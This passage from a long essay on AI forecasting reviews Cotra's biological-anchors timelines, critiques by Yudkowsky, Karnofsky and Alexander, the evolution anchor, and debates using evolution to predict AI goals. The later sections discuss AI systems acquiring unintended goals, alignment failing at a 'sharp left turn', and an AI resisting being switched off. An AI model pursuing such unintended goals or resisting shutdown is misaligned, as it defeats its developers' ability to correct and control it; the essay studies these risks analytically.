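The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate, since $10^{15}$ FLOP per second for $10^9$ seconds is $10^{24}$ FLOP. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher. She expected a higher requirement partly because, again, engineers usually do worse than nature, and partly because $10^{24}$ FLOP was only slightly more than developers had already used on a single model. She thought somebody would probably have noticed if so little were enough.

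### From training compute to a year

In 2020 a dollar bought about $10^{17}$ FLOP, so a run of $10^{33}$ would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, many times more money than exists. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. The price of computing would halve every two and a half years, until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. (The Manhattan Project took about half that share at its peak.)

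She combined these trends with the anchors to estimate the probability that the compute for transformative AI would be affordable before each year. Her estimates were 8% for 2030, 47% for 2050 and 78% for 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Alexander gave more weight to the lifetime anchor and none to the long horizon, cut the spending limit to a tenth, made algorithms improve faster and made prices fall more slowly. Together, these changes only moved the median to about 2065, but some pushed it earlier and others later, so the result is little evidence of how far any one input could move it.

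### Christiano's constant gap

Cotra's tenfold allowance draws on a document of about eight pages by Christiano, who advised her on the report. He compared natural and artificial systems on measures of performance that evolution had favored and engineers had tried to improve, and estimated how far ahead one side was on each. He claimed that at any given time the gap is roughly the same from one field to another. If so, a forecaster could take the gap in a field such as solar energy and apply it to intelligence, where nobody can measure it yet.

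His own figures span five orders of magnitude, though nature is usually ahead, and usually by no more than a few orders of magnitude. Alexander found the table reassuring because it made the gap look finite, but he also noticed that the gap must change over time. A few decades ago solar panels were several orders of magnitude worse than plants, and in a few more decades they may be better.

Cotra also compared AI systems with animals that seem to have similar amounts of computation. For instance, she thought DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft was about as impressive as a honeybee. This comparison is hard to evaluate because there is no task that both could attempt.

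Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, later described the constant gap as the part of the argument that worried him most. He could imagine coming to believe it, but he wanted someone to do a good deal of work first:

1. Specify which measures the claim covers, clearly enough that another person could choose the same ones.
2. Explain why the size of a brain should correspond to the size of a network, and not the brain's training compute to the network's.
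3. Replace the rough estimates with more precise ones.
4. Add more pairs of natural and artificial systems.
5. Repeat the comparison for 1950 or 2000, to see whether the gap was also constant across fields then.
6. Develop a theory of why the gap should be constant, and check that AI falls under it.

Shah sketched a possible theory. If evolution and engineers are both far from the best possible design, how well each does may depend mainly on how much it has searched, and only slightly on the field. The gap between them would then be about the same in every field. This seems most plausible when there is a very large number of possible designs. It fails where either side is close to a physical limit, as telescopes are.

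The fifth test is the easiest to start on. The gap can be the same across fields at every date only if engineering improves at about the same rate in every field. The power-to-weight ratio of the lightest steam engines doubled about every six years in the late nineteenth century, while the energy efficiency of aircraft doubled about every 22 years between the Wright Flyer and the 747-400. Rates this different count against the claim, but these are only two cases, and Christiano might not accept the first because an engine is a component that no animal has.

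Shah didn't blame Open Philanthropy for not running these tests. The tests would take a lot of work from people who had more useful things to do, and he thought he had learned more from research on how fast AI would improve once it got going.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In his 2021 essay, Yudkowsky argued that the method was wrong from the start and that better numbers wouldn't help. He wrote it as a dialogue in which a version of himself debates Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, so he invented his opponents' lines. He says the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires given that knowledge. Moravec had a graph of available computing power but almost no information about the other two factors.

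Yudkowsky compared forecasting AI from the brain's FLOP to forecasting it from the brain's power consumption. Nobody would predict that AI will arrive when people can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently for that number to be useful. He expected them to use computation just as differently, and thought the FLOP comparison looks better only because people know less about it.

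*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* argues that a skilled enough designer could build a mind as capable as a human's with fewer operations than a brain uses. Most neurons fire well under 200 times a second, so brains have to do a huge number of things at once. A chip that does a billion operations one after another can imitate a thousand slow processors working side by side, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some calculations need the result of one step before the next can begin. Neurons are also noisy, and it takes many of them to do exact arithmetic. These limits are a further reason not to treat the brain's $10^{15}$ as a minimum.

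He also doubted that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for any result at a steady rate. If they did, the methods of 2006 could match any result of 2021 with about fifty times as much computing power. That seemed absurd to him, since researchers in 2006 could hardly train a network with a dozen layers.

Christiano had chess results comparing the contributions of hardware and algorithms. With a modern chess program, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. With modern hardware and the old program, it could have won on less than a thousandth of that budget. By that measure, hardware contributed much more than algorithms. But the old program can't reach the playing strength of 2015 on any realistic amount of hardware, so at that level algorithms look far more important. Yudkowsky was right that there is no single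 exchange rate between hardware and algorithms, and any measure of "effective compute" is relative to a level of performance.

Alexander illustrated a related worry with an imaginary Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build spaceships. Because the moon travels through space, the scientist extrapolates the length of ocean liners until they are as big as the moon and, with a little fudging, arrives at 2052. Cayley was wrong about how much engine power flight needed, but the Victorian is extrapolating the wrong variable, so better data would not fix his forecast.

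Computation is a better variable than the length of a ship, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, explained why in his reply to Yudkowsky. He said he would also be interested in power consumption if AI had kept improving as it used more power, if it had shown insect-like abilities when it used about as much power as an insect, and if no better measure were available. Computation meets those conditions reasonably well. Networks keep improving as their training compute grows, and this result doesn't depend on biology. Forecasters need the brain only to estimate how far along that trend to look, and Yudkowsky's objection to that step is still strong.

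### Bounding a date

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the criticisms. He thought AI almost certainly wouldn't arrive through one gigantic run of trial and error, and that data or training methods could delay it even when computing power was plentiful. He used the report only to bound AI timelines. On Cotra's projections, developers could afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing by 2060, and they would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He would therefore be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then.

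He gave it at least a 10% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He said he could sympathise with anyone whose estimate for 2060 was between 25% and 75%.

Using the brain to set an upper bound is more defensible, because the bound doesn't require AI to use computation as a brain does. If somebody finds a method that needs less computation, AI comes earlier and the bound still holds. But the bound does require the method that needs more computation to work, which Yudkowsky also denied. He suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would mostly stop improving not very far above GPT-3's level. Models built on much the same design have since far surpassed that level. Their developers also added new kinds of training, so this isn't a clean test of his prediction, but it does favour Karnofsky's view.

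Yudkowsky also complained that forecasters always put human-level AI about thirty years away, a pattern known as Platt's Law, and that Cotra had too. When Matthew Barnett, another forecaster, fitted a line to past predictions, it didn't match the law well. The match improved after he removed every prediction later than 2100, and the remaining predictions had a median of 25 years. The pattern gives reason to suspect that people adjust uncertain inputs until the answer sounds reasonable. Cotra's report had many inputs she could have adjusted this way, though nothing indicates that she did.

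Alexander gave the report a qualified defence. He thought that natural and artificial systems usually come within a few orders of magnitude of each other, and that researchers tend to find ways to use computing power once enough of it exists. The second idea came largely from Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, who noted that compute for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. Alexander thought these ideas gave the report some weight, though how much weight such an uncertain argument deserves is disputed.

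### The record by 2026

Alexander returned to the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He thought Cotra had been right about most of what her critics attacked. AI had improved mainly because developers built enormous data centres, and no new paradigm had replaced deep learning. But he no longer found the 2050s plausible, and Cotra had moved her median to 2040 in 2022.

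He traced the error to growth in effective compute, relying on a 2025 assessment by John Crox that used Epoch's measurements. Effective compute grew about 10.7 times a year. Cotra had expected about 3.6 times, as had Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of her model in 2023. Their forecasts of spending and prices were close. Most of the error was in algorithms, which improved about threefold a year rather than the 30% they had expected.

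Cotra had written that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source compared six image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 and found that the compute needed to match the oldest had fallen by a factor of 44, or about 1.7 per year. She lowered this to roughly 1.3, because researchers can improve faster on a simple, well-defined test than on something as broad as transformative AI. Even without that adjustment, her estimate would have been well below 3. Alexander's explanation is that matching a 2012 network had become an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the possible gains, whereas algorithms for the hardest tasks still had a lot of room to improve.

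Some critics had predicted this. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong inputs, and gave algorithmic progress as an example of one that deserved more attention. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she expected. He also said that her model was overconfident because it used a single value for each growth rate. If she had given those rates a range, as she did for the anchors, the model would have assigned more probability to early dates.

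When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030. Alexander says that this matches the current mood. The match is weak support for the model, because people's expectations come partly from models like it. Only the arrival of transformative AI, or its absence long after the required compute was available, would test whether the model's anchors are right.

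It is also too early to call the 2050s refuted. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence among experts who were asked to assume that it arrives before 2100. The survey used a demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so this date isn't directly comparable with Cotra's. The institute has also said that its typical expert seems to be underestimating progress. Still, many informed people hold a date that Alexander considers implausible.

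Another of his arguments mixes up two quantities. He says that the shortest of Cotra's horizons is ruled out because AI systems can now do tasks that take people hours. Her effective horizon is how much activity developers need to observe before they can tell whether a change in training helped, not the length of a task that a model can complete. If models can learn to do hours of work from training that consists mostly of predicting the next word, this suggests that short horizons are less limiting than she feared, which would lower the compute required.

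### How sensitive the date is

The effect of each error is easy to calculate if growth is steady. If the requirement is $n$ orders of magnitude above what developers have, and effective compute multiplies by $g$ every year, the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{n}{\log_{10} g}.$$

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ FLOP to train. The middle of Cotra's range is near $10^{35}$ FLOP, about $10^{12}$ times as much.

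| Growth in effective compute per year | Years to grow by 12 orders of magnitude | Years added by a tenfold higher requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 30.7 | 2.6 |
| 3.6 times | 21.6 | 1.8 |
| 6.5 times | 14.7 | 1.2 |
| 10.7 times | 11.7 | 1.0 |
| 19 times | 9.4 | 0.8 |

Raising the rate from 3.6 to 10.7 brings the date forward by ten years. At the slower rate, a forecaster would have to lower the anchor by a factor of about 300,000 to get the same change.

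The 2.5 in the first row is the yearly growth factor that Cotra's trends imply after 2025, when the doubling and halving times above combine to give $2^{1.3}$. Starting from 2020, growth of 2.5 gives a date of about 2051, while 3.6 gives about 2042. So 3.6 can't have been her growth rate for the whole period, and her forecast differs from the measurements by more than Alexander's comparison implies. His review also uses 3.6 for the measured growth in physical compute, before any gain from algorithms, so the number is easy to misread.

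The rows for 6.5 and 19 show how much the wait depends on algorithmic progress. Estimates of that progress vary widely, even for the same kind of model. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, but their data were compatible with five to fourteen months. That range means algorithmic efficiency grows between 1.8 and 5.3 times a year. With physical compute growing 3.6 times a year, the wait for 12 orders of magnitude could be 9 to 15 years.

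Small errors in the biological estimates have little effect on the forecast date, but large ones matter. The brain's computation enters Cotra's formula twice, because a model that does ten times as much computation also has ten times as many weights and therefore needs more examples. If the number of examples rises in proportion to the weights, a tenfold error in the brain estimate becomes a hundredfold error in training compute. Her tenfold allowance for inefficient engineering then adds 3.6 years at the slower rate and 1.9 at the faster one. If the gap between AI and the brain could lie anywhere in the five orders of magnitude that Christiano's examples cover, the uncertainty would be about 18 years at the slower rate and 10 at the faster one.

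The choice of anchor matters even more. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes 23 years to cover at 3.6-fold annual growth and 13 years at 10.7-fold. Alexander is right that the extremes roughly cancel in Cotra's average, but a reader who finds one of them much more convincing should get a very different date.

It is doubtful that effective compute can keep growing 10.7-fold a year. To gain the 12 orders of magnitude at that rate, physical compute would have to increase three-million-fold, and developers can't keep multiplying their budgets once they are spending a noticeable share of a country's income. If spending stopped growing, but the price of compute kept falling at the rate Cotra assumed and algorithms still improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow about fourfold a year, and each further order of magnitude would take 1.7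 years. Algorithmic progress might also slow, since researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

### The brain-lifetime milestone

Kokotajlo's character Shorty expects human-level AI a few years after developers can match a brain's size and lifetime of training, which the plain calculation puts at $10^{24}$ FLOP. Language models have already passed that figure. Epoch AI estimates that training took about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for Google's PaLM, released in 2022, about $2 \times 10^{25}$ for the later GPT-4, and about $5 \times 10^{26}$ for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Keep the Future Human, an essay on AI policy, similarly gives $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ for the GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

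Uncertainty about the brain makes little difference here. Carlsmith's range gives a lifetime total between $10^{22}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP, and Grok 4's training compute exceeds the top of that range. By October 2026, more than four years after PaLM, transformative AI had not arrived, so matching a brain's lifetime compute was not enough with the methods of 2022. The few years Shorty allowed for transformative AI to follow are running out.

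Cotra's version of the lifetime anchor is harder to judge because its median, $10^{28}$ FLOP, assumes the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms have since improved threefold a year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about $10^{29}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and developers have passed her median. If algorithms improved by only 30% a year, it was equivalent to $2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, which is still below her median.

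Whether Shorty was wrong depends on what "size" and "training time" mean, and Kokotajlo didn't define either. The table shows four possible interpretations, assuming a model with a trillion weights trained on ten trillion words, and a human reading speed of four words a second.

| What has to match the brain | Human brain | Large language model | Matched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | $10^{24}$ FLOP | $2 \times 10^{25}$ to $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | Yes, 20 to 500 times over |
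| Length of experience | $10^{9}$ seconds | $2.5 \times 10^{12}$ seconds | Yes, 2,500 times over |
| Number of connections | $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ | $10^{12}$ | No, 100 to 1,000 times too few |
| Computation per second at human speed | $10^{15}$ FLOP | about $10^{13}$ FLOP | No, about 100 times too little |

Developers passed the lifetime total by training fairly small networks for an extremely long time. A supporter of Shorty can therefore say that nobody has yet trained anything as big as a brain, so the few years haven't begun. An opponent can say that total compute is what counts and that the prediction is close to failing. Both readings fit the essay, but someone who committed to total compute in 2021 would have learned something from the result, unlike someone who chooses a definition after seeing the table.

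The definitions also lead to different forecasts. If the number of connections is what matters, developers need models at least about a hundred times larger, which would cost more to train and to run. If total compute is what matters, Grok 4's training already used 500 times as much as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Either AI systems lack something other than scale, or the brain's learning methods are more than 500 times as efficient as those developers use.

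## Using evolution as a precedent for difficulty and behaviour

The brain's learning methods are the product of about 600 million years of nervous system evolution, and some forecasters take that length of time as a sign of how hard intelligence is to build. Others use evolution to predict how AI systems will behave. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, yet people use contraception, so perhaps training will also produce AI systems with goals that nobody intended. Evolution could be a decent guide to difficulty but useless for predicting behaviour, or the reverse.

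### The forecast of October 1903

On 7 October 1903, a flying machine designed by Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, slid off its launching ramp into the Potomac River. Two days later, the *New York Times* printed an unsigned editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. Its forecast is now famous, but people who repeat it often leave out the reasoning.

The editors supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and one with no wings ten thousand. They concluded, 69 days before the Wright brothers flew, that mathematicians and mechanics working together continuously might evolve a real flying machine "in from one million to ten million years".

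The editors reached their forecast by multiplying the time a bird would need to develop flight by a thousand. They thought a machine would take longer because a bird that feels the need to fly keeps trying until it can, while a machine is passive matter. News Talk 1130's *The Arrogant Prediction* (2022) connects the comparison with Darwin's theories, but the idea that a bird improves its wings by effort belongs to Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's older theory.

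The editors were wrong about birds, whose ancestors took millions of years to become good flyers. But if they had corrected that fact and kept their multiplier, they would have forecast billions of years, which is even less accurate. The faulty step is converting evolutionary time into engineering time. Inventors deliberately try to achieve flight, and they can test dozens of wing shapes without waiting for animals to reproduce.

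Engineers took 104 years to achieve powered flight, counting from Cayley's design of 1799. If birds took ten million years (a round number for illustration), engineers were about 100,000 times faster. The editors had assumed engineers would be a thousand times slower, so their conversion from evolutionary to engineering time was wrong by eight orders of magnitude.

Correcting the ratio wouldn't make it useful for forecasting AI. Dividing the 600 million years since the first neurons by 100,000 gives 6,000 years, a forecast hardly anyone would accept. The ratio describes one technology, and nobody could have calculated it until that technology worked.

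The editorial was partly a joke at Langley's expense, so it is unfair to treat it as a careful prediction. But better information was available, because Wright had said in his 1901 lecture that once somebody solved balance and steering, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". By considering which problems remained, he got closer than the editors, who reasoned from how long birds had taken to evolve flight.

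### Cotra's evolution anchor

A year of natural selection and a year of engineering involve different amounts of search, so Cotra's evolution anchor counts computation instead of years. It assumes that training transformative AI would take about as much computation as all animal nervous systems performed from the first neurons to modern humans.

Cotra estimates that the first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly $10^{16}$ seconds. For the computation going on at any moment, she uses nematodes, tiny worms of which about $10^{21}$ are alive at once. One well-studied species has around 7,500 synapses, and she assumes that each worm performs about $10^{4}$ FLOP per second. The total is

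$$10^{16}\ \text{s} \times 10^{21} \times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP/s} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Worms are a reasonable choice because their combined $10^{25}$ FLOP per second is slightly more than the $7 \times 10^{24}$ of seven billion human brains at $10^{15}$ each. For most of history there were also far fewer people than now, but probably about as many worms.

Summaries of the anchor give different figures. *Moore's Law*, a wiki page, gives $10^{43}$ FLOP, but Cotra's own report and Epoch AI's summary both give $10^{41}$. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023) gives an upper bound of about $1.8 \times 10^{40}$, which depends on its thermodynamic estimate. At the growth rates discussed earlier, a hundredfold error would move the date developers reach the anchor by only about two to four years.

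The calculation counts neurons but not the environment they respond to, and this omission could matter much more. Sempere (2022) raises the objection in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. A program that learns to play Go has to keep track of the board, and a rerun of evolution would likewise have to simulate the animals' surroundings. Sempere's examples of environments range from the video game Minecraft, which needs about $5 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per second, to a whole planet simulated in detail.

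One Minecraft world would add almost nothing to Cotra's figure of $10^{25}$ FLOP per second. Neither would the weather-forecasting supercomputer that Sempere mentions, which runs at $6 \times 10^{16}$. But if every worm needed its own Minecraft-sized world, the total would be $5 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP per second, fifty million times Cotra's figure. The objection therefore depends on how detailed the surroundings must be and how many animals can share them. Sempere didn't settle this, and expected most readers to change their forecasts by between 0.1% and 10%.

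Cotra knew that her count could be too low, because simulating the DNA of early animals might take more computation than simulating their few neurons. It could also be too high, because populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need, and which animals survived was often a matter of luck. She left the median at $10^{41}$ partly because these errors might cancel out.

Existing AI gives good reason to doubt that developers will need anything close to the amount of computation evolution used. Cotra estimates that evolution used $10^{25}$ FLOP every second. Training AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, took about $10^{23}$ FLOP, equal to a hundredth of a second of evolution, and training Grok 4 took about 50 seconds' worth. If training were only as efficient as natural selection, both systems should be about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which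 probably resembled tiny jellyfish. Cotra herself made this argument about AlphaStar. She used the evolution anchor mainly as an upper bound, assigning a probability of about 90% that $10^{41}$ FLOP or less would be enough with the methods of 2020.

### An earlier estimate

Shulman and Bostrom (2012) made a similar calculation in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, eight years before Cotra. They calculated that about $10^{25}$ neurons, mostly in insects, are alive at once. They estimated that a computer would need between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron requires.

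Those are speeds, so they have to be multiplied by the $3 \times 10^{7}$ seconds in a year before anyone compares them with Cotra's total. The low end also looks like a slip. Their cheapest neurons need about one operation per second, which gives

$$10^{25} \times 1 \times 10^{9} = 10^{34}\ \text{operations per second},$$

a thousand times more than they printed. With that correction, the totals run from about $3 \times 10^{41}$ to $3 \times 10^{51}$ FLOP, and Cotra's figure is close to the bottom of the range.

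Shulman and Bostrom thought engineers could avoid much of the computation needed to simulate evolution. Much of evolution's search went into things an AI doesn't need, such as the chemistry of cells and the contest between immune systems and parasites. The same lethal mutations also kept recurring. But they couldn't say whether engineers could reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that range is too wide for the calculation to produce a date.

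They were less worried than Sempere about the environment. They argued that a realistic copy of nature might be a poor place to evolve abstract reasoning, and that a simpler, purpose-built environment could work better and use fewer resources. AI systems that prove theorems already develop in such environments.

### Whether evolution got lucky

Even as an upper bound, the evolution anchor is valid only if a rerun of evolution would probably produce intelligence again. Intelligence evolved once on Earth, but we can't conclude from this that it was likely to.

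Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. Under what they call Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from primitive nervous systems to human-level minds, and most planets with life produce intelligent species. Under Hard Intelligence, only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life produces an intelligent species. Either way, everyone who asks how likely intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions needed for anyone to observe something determine what they observe.

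An outsider who picked one planet with life at random and found intelligence there would have strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily. We didn't pick Earth at random, so the intelligence here is weaker evidence. If the universe is big enough for intelligence to arise somewhere whether it evolves easily or not, the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses may be exactly one, in which case our existence favours neither.

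Whether evolution is a precedent depends on a dispute in philosophy. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of the observers who actually exist. In its simplest form, this assumption doesn't make a hypothesis more probable just because the hypothesis implies more observers, whereas the Self-Indication Assumption does.

Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that intelligence evolves on one living planet in ten or on one in a million. Her own existence does not change these odds under the self-sampling assumption, but under the self-indication assumption it multiplies the odds in favour of the one-in-ten rate by 100,000. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the self-indication assumption gives this result with almost no biological evidence, which some people find objectionable.

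### What clever octopuses add

Octopuses provide evidence that avoids this problem. Humans had to descend from animals that became intelligent in order to ask how likely intelligence was to evolve, but our existence didn't require octopuses to become intelligent. Our last common ancestor with them was probably something like a flatworm. If flexible problem-solving were extremely unlikely to evolve from such an animal, we wouldn't expect to find it in another lineage too.

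In slides for a talk on the subject, Shulman lists octopuses, crows and elephants as animals that reached considerable intelligence from that kind of ancestor. He concludes that no very hard step towards their level of intelligence came much after the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago. There could still have been an earlier one, because all these animals inherited nervous systems from the same source.

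The rest of the path could still have been hard. Getting from a crow's intelligence to a human's may have taken extraordinary luck. Or the luck may have come earlier, if the flatworm-like ancestor had an unusually extensible nervous system that all its clever descendants inherited. Clever octopuses would not be surprising in either case, so they raise the probability that human-level intelligence is easy to evolve but can't establish it. Shulman and Bostrom similarly concluded that the evolutionary evidence as a whole excludes many specific ways in which intelligence could have been hard, and so makes human-level AI somewhat more likely to be feasible.

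A forecaster who uses evolution as a precedent also has to assume that engineers can achieve what evolution did. A laboratory might be unable to find something that blind selection can find with a planet and a billion years, and Shulman and Bostrom stress that optimism on this point needs evidence from outside biology.

Language models now provide some of that evidence. Their success doesn't show that intelligence is easy to find from scratch, because they learn from text written by humans, whose intelligence evolved. But developers don't have to start from scratch, so a forecaster in 2026 can learn more about the remaining difficulty from what current systems fail to do than from how many planets have evolved animals as intelligent as crows.

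### The argument about goals

The argument about behaviour uses a different part of the history. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a recent version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection kept genes that led to more surviving descendants. It could only act on results, and never on what an animal wanted.
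2. The genes that spread built brains with drives that tended to go together with reproduction, such as a taste for sweet, energy-rich food.
3. People later became able to satisfy the drives without the result. They invented contraception, and sweeteners such as sucralose that have almost no calories.
4. Training also adjusts an AI system according to its results, and developers can't read its goals off its weights.
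5. So an AI may acquire drives that went together with good results during training, and pursue them in other ways once it has new options.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody could have predicted the details of human preferences. An observer who knew that our ancestors needed energy would not have guessed that their descendants would love something as cold as ice cream. They expect the preferences of an advanced AI to be just as hard to predict, and very unlikely to suit us.

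Yudkowsky's 2008 test was to restate an argument without mentioning the source. This argument passes better than most, because a process that rewards results can't distinguish a system that pursues those results from one that pursues something else that always came with them in training. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues showed this by training a program to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a simple video game level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end.

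However, the restated argument supports less than the book claims. It shows that unintended goals are possible, but doesn't show how common they would be or how far they would be from what developers wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares's claims on both points rely on training being like evolution in further ways.

### The argument about sudden gains

Soares made a second argument in 2022, which people often confuse with the first. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure. For most of the 300,000 years that our species has existed, people lived by hunting and gathering. Then, within about 12,000 years, they went from the first farms to spacecraft, with little change in their brains. An AI's abilities might similarly jump after a long period of modest improvement.

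Soares called such a jump a "sharp left turn" and thought it would break alignment, the match between what an AI system tries to do and what its developers want. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (Cannell, 2023) quotes his prediction that an AI's alignment would turn out "to be shallow, and to fail to generalize" at the moment its abilities jumped.

The claims about goals and speed could each be true without the other, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. AI could acquire bad goals while improving gradually, which would give developers more time to notice. It could also improve suddenly and keep the goals it already had.

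### Pope's reply

The AI researcher Quintin Pope rejected both uses of evolution. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argued that humans made a sudden leap because of a peculiar inefficiency in natural selection. Nearly everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, and only its genes pass to the next generation.

He put rough numbers on the waste. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, during which natural selection makes one. Once people could teach their children, some of that learning survived. Even if only one part in 10,000 did, culture would accumulate knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as genes could:

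$$\frac{1.2 \times 10^{9}}{10^{4}} \approx 10^{5}.$$

On this account, the leap came when culture began to preserve a huge amount of learning that had been going to waste. AI developers have no comparable waste to recover. They put most of their computation into one large model and keep the result, rather than training millions of small models for a lifetime each, deleting them all and making one slight change to the design. Pope doubted that OpenAI used as much computation to tune GPT-4's design as it did for the final training run, let alone a billion times more.

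In a related reply about goals, he argued that evolution shaped human behaviour only indirectly, through a learning process and some built-in rewards. Each brain then learned its own behaviour from its surroundings. Training adjusts the weights that produce an AI's behaviour, so developers have much closer control than evolution had.

He also thought that comparing our ancestors' behaviour with ours was a poor model of an AI that behaves well in training and badly afterwards. Each new brain learns in modern conditions from the start, which makes it more like a fresh training run on different data than a trained model moved to a new environment.

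| Step | Natural selection | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes | Weights |
| Where changes come from | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | A calculation of which way to move each weight |
| What decides which changes last | Number of surviving descendants | Accuracy on each piece of text, then scores for answers and finished tasks |
| How often feedback arrives | Roughly once per generation | Many times a second |
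| What the changes produce | A brain that still has most of its learning to do | A model that can already do the work |
| What happens to later learning | Lost at death, apart from culture | Mostly lost at the end of a conversation, apart from saved notes |
| What happens in new surroundings | New brains grow up in them | The same weights usually have to cope |
| Who can stop and start again | Nobody | The developers |

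The row on feedback supports Pope most clearly. Training uses far more information about behaviour than natural selection does, so it can correct faults that selection could never single out. The row on later learning is less favourable to him. Like evolution, developers discard most of what their models learn in use. If they found a way to pool what millions of copies learn at work, they too would start to benefit from learning that had previously been lost.

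Keeping what AI models learn while running would add much less learning than culture did for humans. If a company spends as much computation running its models as training them, keeping everything they learned would perhaps double the computation that goes into learning. Pope's figure for humans was a factor of 100,000. A jump is therefore possible, but it would probably be much smaller than the human precedent suggests.

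### Objections to Pope

The history of culture is less settled than Pope's calculation suggests. Chimpanzees and whales also learn skills from one another, but their knowledge doesn't build up as ours does. If a small change in the brain made the difference, a small change can have enormous effects once other conditions are in place, which was Soares's worry. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, replied to Pope in October 2023 with the essay *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*.

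Training methods have also come to resemble evolution more closely since Pope wrote, though large differences remain. Developers now train models on hard problems, which the models answer after writing a very long chain of reasoning, and often reward only the answer. A commenter on Pope's essay suggested that this recreates the structure he thought developers would avoid, a long inner process with only occasional correction from outside. Another replied that developers can also use the contents of the reasoning in training, whereas natural selection has no access to what an animal saw or thought. The model also begins each problem with what it has already learned.

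The point about fresh training runs is correct, but a training method that gave good results on the last model could still give different ones on the next. People today have nearly the same genes as people 12,000 years ago, but they grew up to want partly different things because their surroundings differ. Developers likewise reuse a training method on new data for each new model.

Pope went too far in saying that evolution provides no evidence, though his essay does justify giving it little weight. He also named two ways sudden progress could happen, AI systems doing AI research and AI systems gathering their own training data, and argued that forecasters should study those directly. Developers can run experiments on both, which nobody can do with the origin of culture.

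### Animals and ghosts

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist and co-founder of OpenAI, made a related distinction in response to Sutton, who thought that AI researchers should learn from how animals learn. Karpathy said in an essay and in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that developers are not building animals. A zebra can run within minutes of birth because evolution has built so much into its brain. Language models get their starting abilities by imitating text that people put on the internet, so he called them "ghosts".

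In the interview he also described this first stage of training as "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for evolution itself. The phrase shows how loosely the two processes correspond. Learning from text can represent evolution, because it supplies what a model knows before it starts a particular job, or childhood, because the model learns from what people have said.

If Karpathy is right, an animal's drives are a poor basis for predicting an AI's. Language models have no ancestors that starved or fled from predators, but they are trained on a great deal of text by people who feared death and wanted power, and they can imitate such people. An AI that resists being switched off might be imitating them, which would call for different remedies than an evolved instinct would.

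The contrast may also fade as developers train models more by rewarding finished tasks, which makes the models' behaviour depend less on imitation. Karpathy thought training might make the ghosts more like animals over time, or that the two might end up as different as planes and birds.

### Whether humans count as a success

Jacob Cannell accepted that evolution was a useful comparison but drew the opposite conclusion from it. He argued that humans are a great success by evolution's measure, since there are more than 10,000 times as many of us as of a typical species of great ape. If intelligence usually made animals neglect reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of clever species that had died out, but nobody has found any. Most people don't consciously aim to spread their genes, but he saw this as a design detail that mattered less than how successfully humans had reproduced.

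Commenters on Cannell's essay replied that he used the wrong measure of evolutionary success. Natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to other genes in the same population, whether or not the population grows. One commenter, TekhneMakre, gave the example of a gene that helps its carriers reproduce slightly more than others but makes every member of the species reproduce less.

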